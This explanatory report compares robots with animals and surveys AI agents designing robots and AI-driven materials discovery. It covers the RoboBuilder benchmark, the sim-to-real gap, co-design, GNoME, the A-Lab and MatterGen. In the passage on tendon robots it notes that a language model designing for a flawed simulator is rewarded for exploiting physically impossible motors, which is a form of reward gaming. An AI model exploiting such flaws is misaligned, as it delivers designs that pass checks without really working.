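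Stored energy, though, explains more of the gap in range between people and robots than integration does. Burden and colleagues estimate that a 100 kg person carries 18 kg of fat. The cost of transport of 0.34 for human walking counts the energy in food, so we use the full chemical energy of fat tissue, about 9.5 kWh/kg. On paper, the fat would last for about 1,900 km. A robot with a typical 9 per cent of its mass in batteries, at 0.19 kWh/kg, would go 2.3 km at WANDERER's cost of transport, so the person goes about 800 times as far. Energy per kilogram accounts for a factor of 50, cost of transport for 8 and the share of body mass that stores energy for 2. Designers can work on the last two, but a robot that matched people on both would still go only a fiftieth as far.

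For speed and agility, integration is a better explanation, although the table overstates motors' advantage over muscle. Its figures for muscle are averages over a whole cycle of movement, while its figures for motors are maximums for bare motors. A motorized leg also needs a gearbox and often a spring, which add weight and leave much of the motor's power unused. Three complete robot joints in the same study delivered 94, 329 and 426 watts per kilogram, hardly more than good muscle. Motors still have the advantage that they can drive a joint in both directions, while a muscle can only pull and needs another muscle on the other side of the joint.

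The same loss appears in tiny robots. Very small electric motors are weak, so builders often use piezoelectric strips, which bend under a voltage. In the small walking robot HAMR, these strips could deliver over 300 watts per kilogram when they vibrated 1,600 times a second. Attached to the legs, they vibrated 75 times a second and delivered 38 watts per kilogram. A smaller version with faster legs got 160 from the same kind of strip. *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020) found that the motors in small robots had on average 340 per cent more power per kilogram than the corresponding muscles, so HAMR's low power seems to come from a poor match between strip and leg rather than from weak parts.

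Sensors may be part of the explanation too. People have about 5,000 stretch sensors in their muscles and 20,000 touch receptors, which let the nervous system detect how hard a leg is pushing and whether a foot has begun to slip. A robot usually has one angle sensor for each joint. Engineered strain sensors are far more sensitive than biological ones, and network cables carry signals with about a thousandth of the delay of nerves. So a robot could have excellent senses, but builders would have to install and wire thousands of sensors in its limbs.

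Burden and colleagues measured integration only indirectly, by comparing the parts and attributing the remaining gap to how the parts fit together. If they overrated a part, its weakness is therefore counted as poor integration. The 2026 speed comparison also found that the top performance of most four-legged robots rises roughly with motor power, so stronger motors still help, even if they aren't enough to catch up with mammals.

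### Where better design has room

| Machine and property | Present value | Bound or comparison | Ratio | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel plate lattice, stiffness relative to solid steel | 25–28% | 28–29% | 86–100% | 2026 |
| Carbon bar lattice, specific strength (MPa·m³/kg) | 2.03 | 7.5 | 27% | 2025 |
| Airliner wing, weight of the inner structure | today's wings | calculated design, 2–5% lighter | 95–98% | 2017 |
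| Motor without gears, peak torque (N·m/kg) | 14 | 25 | 56% | 2024 |
| Cobalt-oxide battery cell (Wh/kg) | 250 | 380 | 66% | present |
| Walking humanoid, cost of transport | 2.74 | 0.34 (a person) | 12% | 2015 |

Better design has the most room to improve complete mobile machines. Ranger and the animals show that walking can take several times less energy than WANDERER used, with existing motors and frames. The gains would come from choosing the body, gearing, springs and controller together, a kind of search that AI systems could do much more of. Robot joints also have room to improve, since gearboxes waste so much of what the motors can do.

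Batteries need a better material. Better design might bring a cobalt-oxide cell from 66 to 75 per cent of its physical limit, but a robot that has to walk for days on one charge needs a different chemistry or fuel. Strong, light lattices mostly need a manufacturing process that can keep walls thin over a large volume. Dense plate lattices, the inner structure of wings and the efficiency of motors have very little room left to improve.

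It is unclear how much motors can still improve, because the record figures describe short peaks and come from the company that sells the motor. An independent laboratory could settle this by measuring the torque that the best motors sustain for an hour at a fixed winding temperature, and counting the mass of the cooling system. For nanolattices, someone would have to crush a piece at least a centimetre across and compare its strength with that of the small samples.

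Engineers could test how much of the gap comes from integration by changing an existing robot's body shape, gearing and controller while keeping its motors, battery and frame material. If the cost of transport at the same speed fell from 2 or 3 to below 0.5, integration would account for most of the gap. If it barely changed, the parts would be weaker than the comparison with animals suggests, and closing the gap would require better ones.

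## What automatic design has achieved in robots that were built

If integration matters as much as the comparison with animals suggests, a good designer should get much more out of the same parts. Nehme and colleagues at MIT have tested AI agents on roughly that task. In their benchmark, RoboBuilder, the agents must design robots to cross an obstacle, using a box of about 3,000 snap-together bricks, beams, gears, wheels and small motors. People then build the designs and run them.

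Few earlier studies produced hardware. In 2000, researchers built moving trusses designed by an evolutionary algorithm, and in 2020 others assembled a computer's designs from living cells. In the work that Nehme and colleagues review, a person had always defined the possible bodies in advance, for example as a grid of blocks or a set of rules for joining limbs. In 2023, a team led from Northwestern University started an algorithm from a random body without legs. Within seconds, on an ordinary computer, it produced a legged walker, which the team moulded in silicone and drove with air. RoboBuilder's agents can choose among far more kinds of machine because they may build anything the box allows.

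### Ten obstacles and one box of parts

The obstacles are a ramp, a wall, steps, a gap, a gap with a drop, a narrow bridge, a rope, round bumps, a seesaw and a U-turn on a tilted plate. Each has three levels of difficulty. At a higher level the ramp is steeper or the wall higher, and the robot has less time. The agent submits a robot and a timed list of motor commands. The robot has no sensors, so it cannot correct a mistake once it starts.

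A design passes in simulation if it reaches the goal in time and stays upright there for five seconds. It has to do this under three conditions: from the planned start, from a start one millimetre to the side, and with commands arriving 50 milliseconds late. An agent gets 30 simulations for each task. If it fails, it gets 30 more and may design one 3D-printed part, of which the robot can use up to four copies.

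Nehme and colleagues tested four language-model agents that write and run code: Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI. Counting designs with printed parts, the agents passed 39 of 40 tasks at level 1, 28 of 40 at level 2 and 19 of 40 at level 3. Most of their robots were wheeled vehicles. Where wheels would not work, the agents designed walkers, cable cars that hang from a rope, and "whegs", rimless spoked wheels that can step over obstacles.

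Random search and an evolutionary algorithm, with the same parts and 30 simulations per task, passed nothing. This comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the evolutionary algorithm kept six robots in each generation and so had only five generations, while such algorithms usually need hundreds of tries or more. With 300 simulations per task, the two searches passed three of 20 runs at level 1. Nehme and colleagues call them a reference rather than the strongest possible search. Still, when the agents passed, they needed a median of only 8.5 to 12 simulations, so they clearly started with something the searches lacked.

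That something is probably engineering knowledge the models gained in training. Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score, passed with its first idea in 57 per cent of its runs. But knowledge wasn't enough by itself. When the models had to produce a design in one attempt, without a simulator, the best of them passed two of the 30 tasks.

The agents also searched narrowly. About two-thirds of the changes between one simulation and the next only adjusted the same machine, and 4 per cent switched to a different concept. Failed runs went a median of 33 simulations without progress. Yet switching to a new kind of robot raised the best result, on average, three to four times as much as refining the old one. No agent in the 22 failed runs tried a kind of robot that had solved the task for another agent. Agents that tried more ideas did not pass more often. The agents seem to need better ideas about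 which machine to build, which extra simulations would not supply.

### How many designs worked on the real course

Nehme and colleagues first simulated the robots with public data about the parts. Of the first 22 designs, 15 passed in that simulator, but all 15 failed when built, in 44 tries. With so few designs, the true success rate could have been as high as about 18 per cent, but even then the simulator would have been wrong about at least four in five of the designs it passed, making it a poor guide to which robots would work.

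The videos showed effects the simulator had missed. Tyres gripped less than in the simulation, long frames sagged, joints pulled apart, and gears lifted out of contact with each other. Nehme and colleagues then had Opus 5.5 correct the simulator. The agent could request measurements, which the researchers made on the real parts. For example, they tilted a course board until a plain brick began to slide. This happened at 23 degrees, and the tangent of that angle gives the coefficient of friction, 0.42. They also hung weights from a pinned joint, which held only 46 grams one centimetre from the pin, compared with the 250 grams expected from public data.

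The agent then compared the videos with the simulation, moment by moment, and added effects that the simulator had left out, such as joints that peel open slowly and batteries whose voltage drops under load. It kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the videos used for tuning and also predicted a separate set of runs correctly. The final simulator predicted 35 of 38 runs correctly, which slightly overstates its accuracy because the agent had tuned it on most of those runs. The designs that the agents made afterwards are a better test because nobody had used them for tuning.

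| Level | Tasks | Designs that passed in simulation | Designs that crossed the real course | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 39 | 30 | 77% |
| 2 | 40 | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| All | 120 | 86 | 57 | 66% |

The sim-to-real gap had therefore shrunk from 100 per cent to 34 per cent, which took 26 robots and about 27 hours of building and testing. It was still wide at level 3, though 19 designs are too few to measure it closely. The gap was probably wider there because a harder obstacle pushes the parts closer to their limits. If the simulator overestimates the tyres' grip by a tenth, a robot with grip to spare on an easy ramp will still climb it, but one that only just climbs a steep ramp in simulation will fail on the real one. If this explanation is right, the gap will tend to widen as designs approach their limits, where the largest gains would have to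 come from.

Nehme and colleagues then gave each failure at levels 1 and 2 back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent had to compare the videos with its own simulation and write down where they differed and which component was responsible. It could make a small change to its copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the old design fail in simulation as it had in the videos. The new design had to pass in this stricter simulator and in at least three of five further runs with random errors in motor speed, torque and similar quantities.

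One robot designed by Opus 5.5 had spoked wheels that crossed the bumps in simulation but spun against a ridge on the real course. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck too. It then designed a robot with whegs (wheel-legs) and worm gears (screw-like gears that turn slowly with a lot of force), which crossed the bumps.

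Across all such cases, one round of redesign cut the failures from 18 to 5 and raised the share of designs that worked from 73 to 93 per cent. Many of the successful redesigns replaced the mechanism instead of adjusting it. The 93 per cent includes designs revised after the agent watched its robot fail on the same course, so it doesn't predict how often a first design will work on a new course. Nehme and colleagues did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from that of watching the video.

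A robot counted as a success if it crossed in any of up to three tries. Only 68 per cent of the individual tries at levels 1 and 2 succeeded, which would be too low for a machine that has to work every day. But these robots had no sensors, which could have helped them correct some of the errors that stopped them, so the test probably overstates the gap for most modern robots.

The agents spent roughly 250 hours on the crossing designs, and people spent about 156 hours building and testing those that passed. If the agents had needed no time, the work would have gone about 2.6 times as fast, assuming that each step waits for the one before. The number of prototypes needed fell by a larger factor once the simulator was corrected. With the first simulator, 15 prototypes were not enough to get one working robot at any level. With the corrected one, a designer needs an average of 1.4 prototypes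 at levels 1 and 2, and 2.4 at level 3. These results support the view that a good simulator can remove most rounds of testing, but also that people have to build things first to get a good simulator.

### Lighter and faster robots

Because crossing an obstacle is a pass-or-fail task, Nehme and colleagues tested optimisation directly by giving each agent 50 more simulations to make its robot as light as possible, and another 50 to make it as fast as possible. Depending on the agent, the lightest designs weighed a median of 52 to 70 per cent as much as the agent's first passing design for the same task, and the fastest took 22 to 58 per cent as long to cross.

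These gains look large partly because the starting point was poor. The median passing design had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest design that passed the same task, and a quarter of all the pieces were pins, bushes and connectors that only joined other parts. The median design would take about 80 minutes to assemble, and pieces already in place would get in the way of 20 others. Nobody had asked the agents for a lean robot or one that was easy to assemble. The study doesn't include a robot designed by an experienced engineer, which would have been a much better comparison.

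The lightest designs from different agents were often nearly the same. On the easiest bridge, all four agents arrived at the same sort of compact car, weighing between 166 and 176 grams. On the easiest ramp, their lightest designs weighed 178 to 184 grams. Every robot has to carry at least one motor, a battery box and a receiver, so the minimum weight possible with the available parts is probably not far below these figures. Still, four similar language models may overlook the same designs, so their agreement is only weak evidence that nothing lighter exists.

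The agents differed much more in speed. Their fastest crossings of the same ramp ranged from 0.90 to 3.14 seconds, and Opus 5.5 was the fastest agent on 23 of the 30 tasks. An evolutionary algorithm started from a complete example car, adjusted 19 numbers such as the gearing and the distance between the wheels, and crossed that ramp in roughly 2 to 2.6 seconds, judging by its published score. Two of the four agents were no faster. Ordinary search seems to work well once someone has supplied a working machine, and the agents' advantage lies more in finding one.

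All of these gains exist only in simulation. The agents used 11,689 of their 16,427 simulations to make robots lighter and faster, but the researchers built only the designs for the crossing tasks, apart from one lightweight robot that they filmed in place of a crossing design and that failed on the real course. An algorithm that removes all the weight a robot doesn't need in simulation also removes the margin that protects it against the simulator's errors. The lightest and fastest designs would therefore probably do worse on the real course than the 66 per cent that ordinary designs achieved.

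### One robot for all ten obstacles

Real machines usually have to meet many requirements at once. Nehme and colleagues therefore asked each agent to design a single robot, with a 3D-printed frame, that could cross all ten obstacles at level 1, and allowed 300 simulations. The agents had succeeded on nine or ten of these obstacles when they could design a new robot for each. Their all-purpose robots crossed three to six in simulation and two to six on the real courses.

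The requirements conflict. A robot needs a high body to clear the bumps, a narrow one to stay on the bridge, a long reach to get over the wall and a light body that can hang from the rope. None of the four robots combined these features. Several optimisation constraints were active together, and a change that helped the robot with one obstacle made it fail another.

Dividing the work helped somewhat. In one arrangement, ten specialist agents each designed robots for one obstacle, and another agent combined their designs. With the best versions, three of the four models solved seven obstacles, although an early version had lowered Opus 5.5's total from five to two. Each version ran only once, so a difference of one obstacle means little. GPT-6 Astra's specialists had solved nine obstacles separately, but the combined robot failed on the rope and the U-turn.

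In another arrangement, the agents first had to write down measurable requirements, such as ground clearance and spare motor torque, and the program simulated only designs that met them all. Of 88 designs by Opus 5.5 that met every requirement on its list, 67 still failed in simulation, mostly by getting stuck, so the lists left out much of what a robot needs in order to get across. Engineers also struggle to list every requirement when they state a design problem for an algorithm, and this gets harder as a machine has more to do.

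### Tentacles, grippers and a walking robot

Nehme and colleagues' agents worked with rigid parts whose shapes they knew exactly. In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a harder kind of machine, the continuum robot, which bends along its whole length like a tentacle. Motors pull on cables, called tendons, that run through a chain of short segments. When asked for such a robot in one step, the language model GPT-5 almost never produced a file that the simulator could run, so Chen and colleagues had it work in rounds. A program tested each design for faults such as collapsing or hitting itself, and another copy of the model judged whether the design made sense for the task.

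The study covered 14 tasks, including pushing a button, catching a moving object and crawling through a tunnel, with 15 designs generated for each. About 96 per cent of the designs were physically plausible in simulation. After a controller was trained for each design, about 27 per cent did their task. The success rate was 79 per cent for pushing a button, 7 per cent for opening drawers, and zero for brushing a wall with a steady force. A design cost an average of 73 cents and took under nine minutes, not counting controller training.

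Chen and colleagues then picked three designs that had done well in simulation, printed the parts and assembled them. All three grip objects. One catches them by curling into a spiral, and another closes six twisting fingers around small things. The real robots moved much as the simulated ones had, but the researchers judged this by eye. Because they chose the three from about 210 designs, the study does not show how often such designs fail when built. It measured success at the tasks and gave no figure for energy. It compared designs from different language models but did not include a gripper designed by an engineer.

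Choosing grippers also avoided the serious problem of fitting motors into the robot's body, because the gripper tasks provided a large base with room for them. A robot that crawls would usually have to carry its own. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulated motors delivered more power for their size than almost any real motor could, because the simulator ignored the motors' bulk, weight and heat. Some simulated tendons also passed through other parts of the body. A language model that designs for such a simulator is rewarded for breaking physical limits, much like the algorithm that returned walls of negative thickness.

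Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LACE-CRAFT*, built a four-legged robot from a shape generated by an image-to-3D program and trained its walking controller in simulation. People had to design the screw holes and fastenings by hand, and the researchers left off the head and tail to make printing simpler and cheaper. They did not calculate the stresses in the printed parts, and the thin connections tended to break. A video of the robot walking indoors shows that a picture can be turned into a working machine, but there are no measurements of speed or energy use to show how well it performs.

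### What it costs to design body and controller together

RoboBuilder's motor commands are simple lists, so the agents could change a robot's body without training a new controller. Most walking robots need a trained controller, and co-design takes so much computation because that controller must be retrained for each new body. The simulated robots in Wen and colleagues' main experiment show how much of the gain depends on the body and how much on the training.

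The experiments used five standard simulated creatures, including a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker. The arrangement of limbs stayed the same, while language models changed the sizes of the body parts and the reward. The reward is the number that a controller learns to increase during training. The score added up the creature's distance from its starting point at each moment, so it favoured creatures that quickly went a long way, however much energy they used. The new method and an earlier one, which trained each controller from scratch, each tried 30 new designs. The new method scored 6 to 92 per cent higher than the earlier one on all five creatures. It also scored 1.5 to 2.3 times as high as the original bodies with their hand-written rewards on four creatures, and nearly 11 times as high on a swimmer.

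In the new method, each new body starts with the controller of the best robot so far. The old body also gets more practice, so a new design has to beat further training of the old one. In the second round of one search with the ant, a new body with a new reward scored 54,600, which was 35 per cent more than the 40,300 that the old body scored with the same amount of extra practice. Redesign brought no further gain after that, at least within 30 designs. In the next two rounds, more practice with the same body beat every new design, and in the last round nothing beat the robot that the search already had.

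Some of the advantage over the original bodies also comes from practice rather than shape, since the final controllers had trained for several rounds. Nobody had optimised the original bodies for speed, so a factor of two over a standard test creature is a much smaller achievement than the same gain over a machine that a company has been improving for years.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free*, asked more directly when changing the body is worthwhile. They simulated a flat robot arm with two joints that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted either the controller alone or both the controller and the lengths of the arm's two links. In one example, optimising both took 20 to 30 generations to settle at an error score of about 0.02, while optimising the controller alone took about 100 generations and ended at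 0.03.

Changing the links helped when the target lay near an obstacle or at the edge of the arm's reach. In open space, the arm with changed links and the fixed arm did about equally well, and in a few places the fixed arm did better. This makes sense because no controller can make an arm reach further than its links allow, and new link lengths add little to an arm that already reaches everything. A survey by Wang and colleagues describes a related trade-off. A passive walker, a pair of legs without software, can walk stably because of its shape alone, but only under narrow conditions, while more versatile bodies need more elaborate controllers.

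This suggests that co-design can most improve machines whose bodies suit their tasks badly. Humanoids may be among these, since their shape suits human workplaces rather than efficient walking or lifting. Welding arms and other machines that engineers have refined for one job over decades probably have much less to gain.

Another way to reduce the computation is to reuse lessons from earlier designs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Becomes Memory*, simulated robots made of grids of soft, rigid and contracting blocks. A search tries between 250 and 1,000 bodies, and each body's controller trains for about half a million steps. After each batch, a language model writes down rules, such as which frames support a load and which shapes tip over, and uses them to suggest the next bodies.

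Averaged over three runs, the method beat an evolutionary algorithm on all seven tasks, but by very different margins. It scored 9.55 against 9.54 for walking, 8.19 against 6.40 for carrying an object, and 6.67 against 5.58 for jumping. On average it matched the evolutionary algorithm's final result after about 60 per cent as many tries. This advantage is far smaller than the one in RoboBuilder, where no design found by search passed. The difference is consistent with the suspicion that RoboBuilder's searches had too small a budget. When the design is only a five-by-five grid, an evolutionary algorithm with a few hundred tries can reach most of the same score without any knowledge of engineering. These block robots were only tested in simulation, so the scores can be used to rank search methods but can't show that a better physical machine exists.

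### What a test on industrial machines would need

None of the experiments measured energy use. RoboBuilder scored mass and time, and the others scored distance, accuracy or success at a task. So they can't show whether automatic design would close the eightfold gap in cost of transport between a walking humanoid and a person, where better design seems to have the most room. The experiments also compared AI designs with other automatic designs or standard test bodies, not with the work of a good engineer.

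Many of RoboBuilder's failures came from snap-together joints, which come apart under loads that bolts and welds would withstand, or from tyres slipping on smooth boards. An industrial machine would have fewer of these failures, so its sim-to-real gap could be smaller in this respect. But a large machine also has problems that a half-kilogram robot doesn't, such as overheating motors, metal fatigue and damaging falls. RoboBuilder's robots ran for seconds, while an industrial gearbox has to last for years. The agents also took nearly all their parts from a box, whereas much of the improvement in industrial machines comes from parts that engineers design for one machine, such as a motor wound for one speed.

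Prototypes were also unusually quick to build, at less than two hours each, so the team could make 135 robots and discard the first 15. A company whose prototype takes four months could not correct its simulator this way, although it may already have years of test data from earlier models.

Some of this could be tested fairly easily with RoboBuilder. A half-kilogram robot with a cost of transport of 1 uses about five joules per metre, which a sensor on the battery could measure. The agents could then compete for the lowest energy use, and human engineers could attempt the same tasks with the same box and the same 30 simulations. The team could also build the 40 lightest designs from level 1, which would take about 70 hours at its usual pace. If most of them crossed the real course, the gains in simulation would be much more credible.

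The more important test would use a machine that people already buy, such as a four-legged inspection robot. An AI system and an experienced engineering team would each redesign it with the same motors, battery cells, frame material, budget and number of prototypes. An independent laboratory would then measure the energy each robot needs to carry the same load over the same route at the same speed. It would also run several copies of each robot for at least 1,000 hours, because a single copy might be unusually good or bad.

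If the AI system's robot used half the energy of the engineers' robot and lasted as long, that would be strong evidence that machines on sale today could be improved a lot in ways people have missed. If both redesigns beat the original by a similar amount, the room for improvement would be real, but it would be there because the original maker had not spent enough on design. If neither did much better than the original, the parts would be the limit, and further gains would need better motors, batteries or materials. The organisers would also have to record how many prototypes each side used, since an AI system that needed two where engineers needed ten would speed up development even if its final robot were no better.

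## Whether new materials can raise the limits

Replacing steel with carbon-fibre composite cuts the weight of the hanging rod to about a twelfth, so a better material can change a limit if somebody can make enough of it. Since 2023, AI systems have proposed hundreds of thousands of new materials. Laboratories have made a small share of them, and none appears to be used in a machine that people can buy.

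### From a candidate crystal to a usable material

Most of this work concerns inorganic crystals, which are solids such as metals, oxides and salts whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. To generate candidates for the search, a program can swap one element for another in a known crystal, or a neural network trained on known crystals can propose new arrangements of atoms.

The next step is to predict which candidates would hold together. Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of each candidate's atoms from quantum mechanics. Even a candidate with a low energy tends to fall apart if the same atoms would have a lower energy as a mixture of other compounds. Suppose elements X and Y form two known compounds, X₃Y at −0.2 electronvolts per atom and XY₃ at −0.4, measured against the pure elements. A sample with equal amounts of X and Y can split into these two compounds, with half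 the atoms in each, for an average of −0.3. A new compound XY at −0.25 would therefore tend to fall apart, while one at −0.35 would be stable.

Researchers call the boundary of lowest energies the convex hull, and count a candidate as stable if it lies on or below the hull of competing materials. A candidate can lose that status if someone finds a more stable competitor, which lowers the hull. Small errors in energy can also change whether a candidate counts as stable. Density functional theory (DFT) calculations are slow, so researchers often use neural networks to pick which candidates to calculate. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests these networks on stability, because a network that predicts energy well may still predict stability poorly. For example, if the true energy of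 XY is −0.28, a network predicts −0.32, and the hull lies between the two, the network is off by only 0.04 but wrongly predicts that XY is stable.

Similar calculations predict some properties, such as stiffness. Strength is harder to predict because it depends on flaws and grains that form when a factory melts, rolls or presses the material.

A laboratory then mixes the ingredients, heats them and identifies what has formed, usually with X-ray diffraction. Regular layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each crystal gives its own pattern of peaks. After that, researchers must measure the property that made the candidate interesting and work out how to make the material by the tonne.

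### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

*Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) announced that GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, had found 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 stable ones. According to Freethink's *Google AI discovers 2.2 million new materials for a host of technologies*, researchers elsewhere had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are physically sensible, but it doesn't show that GNoME led anyone to a material.

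Cheetham and Seshadri, two chemists with decades of experience in finding new compounds, reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024) and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. They picked ten entries at random and matched all ten to structures already on record, usually more symmetrical ones. This suggests that at least three-quarters of the list would also match known structures. Nearly 42,000 entries, about 11 per cent, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, of which a tonne of uranium ore yields less than a milligram.

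Most of the false novelty comes from ignoring disorder. DFT describes a crystal at absolute zero, with every atom in its assigned place. In a furnace, two similar elements often mix at random on the same kind of site. Mixing them half and half gives each of those atoms an entropy of k ln 2. At 1,000 °C this lowers the free energy, which determines the stable structure, by 0.076 electronvolts per mixed atom. An ordered crystal forms at this temperature only if its energy is lower than the disordered crystal's by more than that. GNoME placed terbium and samarium on separate sites in one prediction, but they are so similar that such a large energy difference is unlikely. Without it, the real product would be a random mixture with a structure that chemists already know.

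A known structure with different elements can still be a better material, so the criticism doesn't make the list worthless. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that GNoME had found a new composition in one complicated family of alloys. But a list of 380,000 stable crystals is much less than 380,000 new materials. *Beyond Structure* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that chemists had made only 2 per cent of more than 50,000 phases that DFT surveys had predicted. Chemists had probably never tried to make most of the others, so 2 per cent is not a success rate.

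### The A-Lab and its correction

Measuring the success rate of predictions requires trying a fixed set of them and counting the failures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports such a test using the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The A-Lab spent 17 days trying to make materials selected from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals. The researchers had also checked these targets against DeepMind's data.

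For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and X-rayed it. Another program used the peaks in the X-ray pattern to work out how much of the product was the target. If it was less than half, an algorithm looked for a better route. For one calcium iron phosphate, the first recipes formed intermediate compounds so stable that turning them into the target released only 0.008 electronvolts per atom. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that released 0.077, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

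The original A-Lab paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. Two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. In other cases, a mixture of known compounds explained the X-ray pattern better than the target did.

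In *Author Correction*, the A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) replied that they had meant the compounds were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and marked the other four as inconclusive. They also removed a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets.

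In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the argument about novelty. The disagreement about what the samples contained is partly about definitions, because the team counts a partly disordered version of its target as a success. The stricter definition seems better for someone choosing a material, because the properties were calculated for the ordered crystal.

The A-Lab shows that robots can do the routine work quickly. It tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day, and 30 per cent of them produced their target. At its pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one such laboratory would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, and 100 laboratories would need about three years. Slow reactions explained 11 of the 17 failed targets, and people made two of the 17 by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature.

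### MatterGen and a test of 34 predictions

GNoME's search produced stable crystals without regard to their uses. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystals with requested properties. Tian Xie, who led the work, told Nature that this is much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force.

*A generative model for inorganic materials design* describes a test in which the model was asked for crystals with four values of bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a solid resists being squeezed. It generated 8,192 candidates for each value, or 32,768 in all. Filters for novelty and stability left 75, and experts chose four of these to make. One was made successfully, an oxide of tantalum and chromium. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa, about a quarter lower than the 222 GPa predicted by density functional theory (DFT).

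*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) found that the oxide matches one that chemists first reported in 1971 and that was in MatterGen's reference data. The novelty filter missed the match because the prediction was ordered and the known material is disordered. The known oxide's bulk modulus is 181 GPa, so the search had returned a slightly worse version of a known material. The only other matches to known compounds that Juelsholt found among MatterGen's published predictions were some iron oxides, which its developers had already flagged as probably disordered.

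In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tested predictions by trying to make 34 compounds that three public databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and heated some of the samples for another week at 1,000 °C. Eight compounds formed as ordered crystals, two of them in a different structure from the one predicted to be most stable. Three of the eight were already known, and by a strict count three were entirely new.

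| Project | Candidates | Tried | Made | New to science | Useful property measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME (2023) | 380,000 | not counted | 736, by other laboratories | disputed | not reported |
| A-Lab (2023, corrected 2026) | 57 | 57 | 36 | none, according to Leeman and colleagues | none |
| MatterGen (2025) | 32,768 | 4 | 1 | none, according to Juelsholt | 1 |
| University of Florida (2026) | 34 | 34 | 8 | 3 | none |

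None of the four projects has reported that any of its materials is on sale. The three new Florida compounds are 63 to 93 per cent platinum by weight, so they seem unlikely to be used to build robots.

Of 31 targets that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another. Di Gianluca and colleagues also found that three tests would have picked out the successes. A target had to lie below the hull, have a low probability of disorder according to a neural network, and be calculated to keep its crystal structure under small vibrations. Eight of the 11 targets that passed all three tests formed, and none of the other 23 did. The researchers derived this rule from these same 34 results, so it will probably do worse on new targets.

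Chemists did much better when they worked with familiar kinds of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier study of one family of compounds, those with 18 outer electrons per formula unit, whose rules of stability are well understood. The researchers tried to make 16 predicted compounds and succeeded with 15. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, which are less familiar, and made none. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, likewise argue that AI has to work together with chemical insight, because data on materials are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

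Automated laboratories have had clearer success at improving known materials. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules that ran 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals. It tuned their brightness and colour purity at six target colours, then scaled up the synthesis thirtyfold. Liquids are easier for robots to handle than hot solids. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) lists high temperatures and multi-step processes among the main obstacles to automating work on inorganic materials, and most metals and magnets need both. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that an AI system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory can turn a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot, but still needs expert supervision.

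### What a better magnet could do

Robot motors depend on permanent magnets, whose strength has a simple physical bound. A magnet's own poles create a field H inside it that opposes its magnetisation. The flux density inside is therefore

B = B_s − μ₀H,

where B_s is the saturation magnetisation, the most magnetism the material can have, and μ₀ is a constant of nature, about 1.26 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units. Engineers compare magnets by the energy product, B times H, which determines how strong a field a given volume of magnet can maintain across the gap in a motor. The product H(B_s − μ₀H) is largest when H is B_s/(2μ₀), so it can never exceed

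B_s²/(4μ₀).

The strongest magnets on sale use a compound of neodymium, iron and boron. Its saturation magnetisation of about 1.6 tesla limits their energy product to about 510 kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). The best laboratory magnets have reached about 474 kJ/m³, 93 per cent of that limit, and strong commercial grades reach about 410. The field rises only with the square root of the energy product, so a neodymium magnet at the limit would have about 12 per cent more flux than a good commercial one.

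A different material could have a much higher bound. Pure iron, with a saturation magnetisation of 2.15 tesla, has a bound of 920 kJ/m³. But a magnet can reach its bound only if its coercivity, or resistance to demagnetisation, is at least B_s/(2μ₀), and iron's coercivity is less than a thousandth of that. In a neodymium magnet, the iron supplies most of the magnetism, and the neodymium makes it hard to turn the magnetisation away from one axis of the crystal. Coercivity also depends on the size and coating of the grains, so bad processing can ruin a good magnetic material.

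A magnet with twice the energy product wouldn't double a motor's torque, because the iron core can carry only a limited amount of flux. It would mostly let designers use less magnet material. For robots, a magnet about as good as today's but made without rare earths, the group of metals that includes neodymium, would probably be more valuable.

### Rare earths and their substitutes

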